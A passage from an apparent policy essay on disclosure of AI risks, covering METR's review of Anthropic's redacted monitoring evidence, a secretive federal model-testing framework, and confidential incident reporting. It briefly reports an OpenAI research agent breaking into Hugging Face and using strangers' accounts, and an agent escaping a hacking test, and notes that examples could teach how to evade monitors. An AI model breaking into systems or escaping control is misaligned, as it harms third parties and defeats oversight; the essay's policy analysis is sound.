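Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could have agreed that the risk was low and still overestimated the monitoring. A redacted report can therefore mislead people even if every sentence in it is true. Anthropic may still have had good security reasons to withhold the examples, since someone could learn from them how to avoid its monitors.

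Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR see the evidence and publish criticism of it. Charnock and colleagues mention that Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models, for the first comparison of such risks across companies. All of this was voluntary, so a company with something serious to hide could refuse or limit the questions, as OpenAI did when it restricted METR's investigation of the break-in to one week.

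### A federal framework with secret terms

The US government tests some models itself. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that the result works like a licensing system, although the order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

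The government had already shown it could pressure companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

In early November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose details of the framework. Officials have good reason to keep some of it secret, because developers could train models to pass published test questions, and a test of weapons knowledge might contain dangerous information. But they could publish the rules without the questions, so that people outside the government could know which models it tests, what counts as failing and how a company can appeal.

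Without those rules, nobody can tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company. They might approve a firm that had pleased the administration faster than one that had criticised it. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the secrecy makes it hard to find out. Secrecy also prevents scientists from pointing out a weak test the way Adrian Kent did with the published risk estimate for the Brookhaven collider.

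A framework tied to release also does not cover models used only internally. The 30-day period before release would never have begun for the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

Federal rules could also replace some of the state ones. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. California would not necessarily receive copies of the reports, whereas New York's similar provision requires them. If the federal government also kept the reports secret, California could know less about its own AI companies than it does now.

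### Public disclosure or a confidential report?

Companies have a strong case for reporting some things in confidence. A public description of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack before other developers fix the same weakness. Confidentiality may also make staff more candid. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. Pilots who report an unintentional violation can avoid some penalties. The system has received more than a million reports, many of them about mistakes that nobody else would have noticed.

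Removing names works less well in AI because there are few frontier developers. If California's annual summary described one escape from a hacking test, most readers would guess which company it was. To prevent this, the state might make the summary so general that other developers learned nothing from it.

Confidential reporting also depends on the regulator being willing and able to act. A regulator may lack the staff to understand what it reads, or may want the local industry to succeed. Legislators and journalists can't notice that it ignored a warning they never knew about. The METR review suggests a partial solution: a reviewer sees the confidential evidence and publishes its own conclusion. The public then learns how far to trust the company without seeing how to defeat its safeguards. This works only if the company can't choose a friendlier reviewer or stop publication.

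A company can usually disclose that a capable internal model exists, what kind of work it does, and whether an outsider has examined it, because these facts need little protection. Competitors may learn something from them, but they already learn a good deal from the charts and mathematical results that companies choose to publish. Companies should usually give the details of safeguards to a regulator first, with a date by which they must publish them or justify a further delay.

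People whose systems an agent has entered need information sooner than the public or the regulator, but neither state law requires a developer to warn them. If anyone at OpenAI noticed its agents using strangers' Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, a duty to tell the affected company within 72 hours would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face by 29 May.
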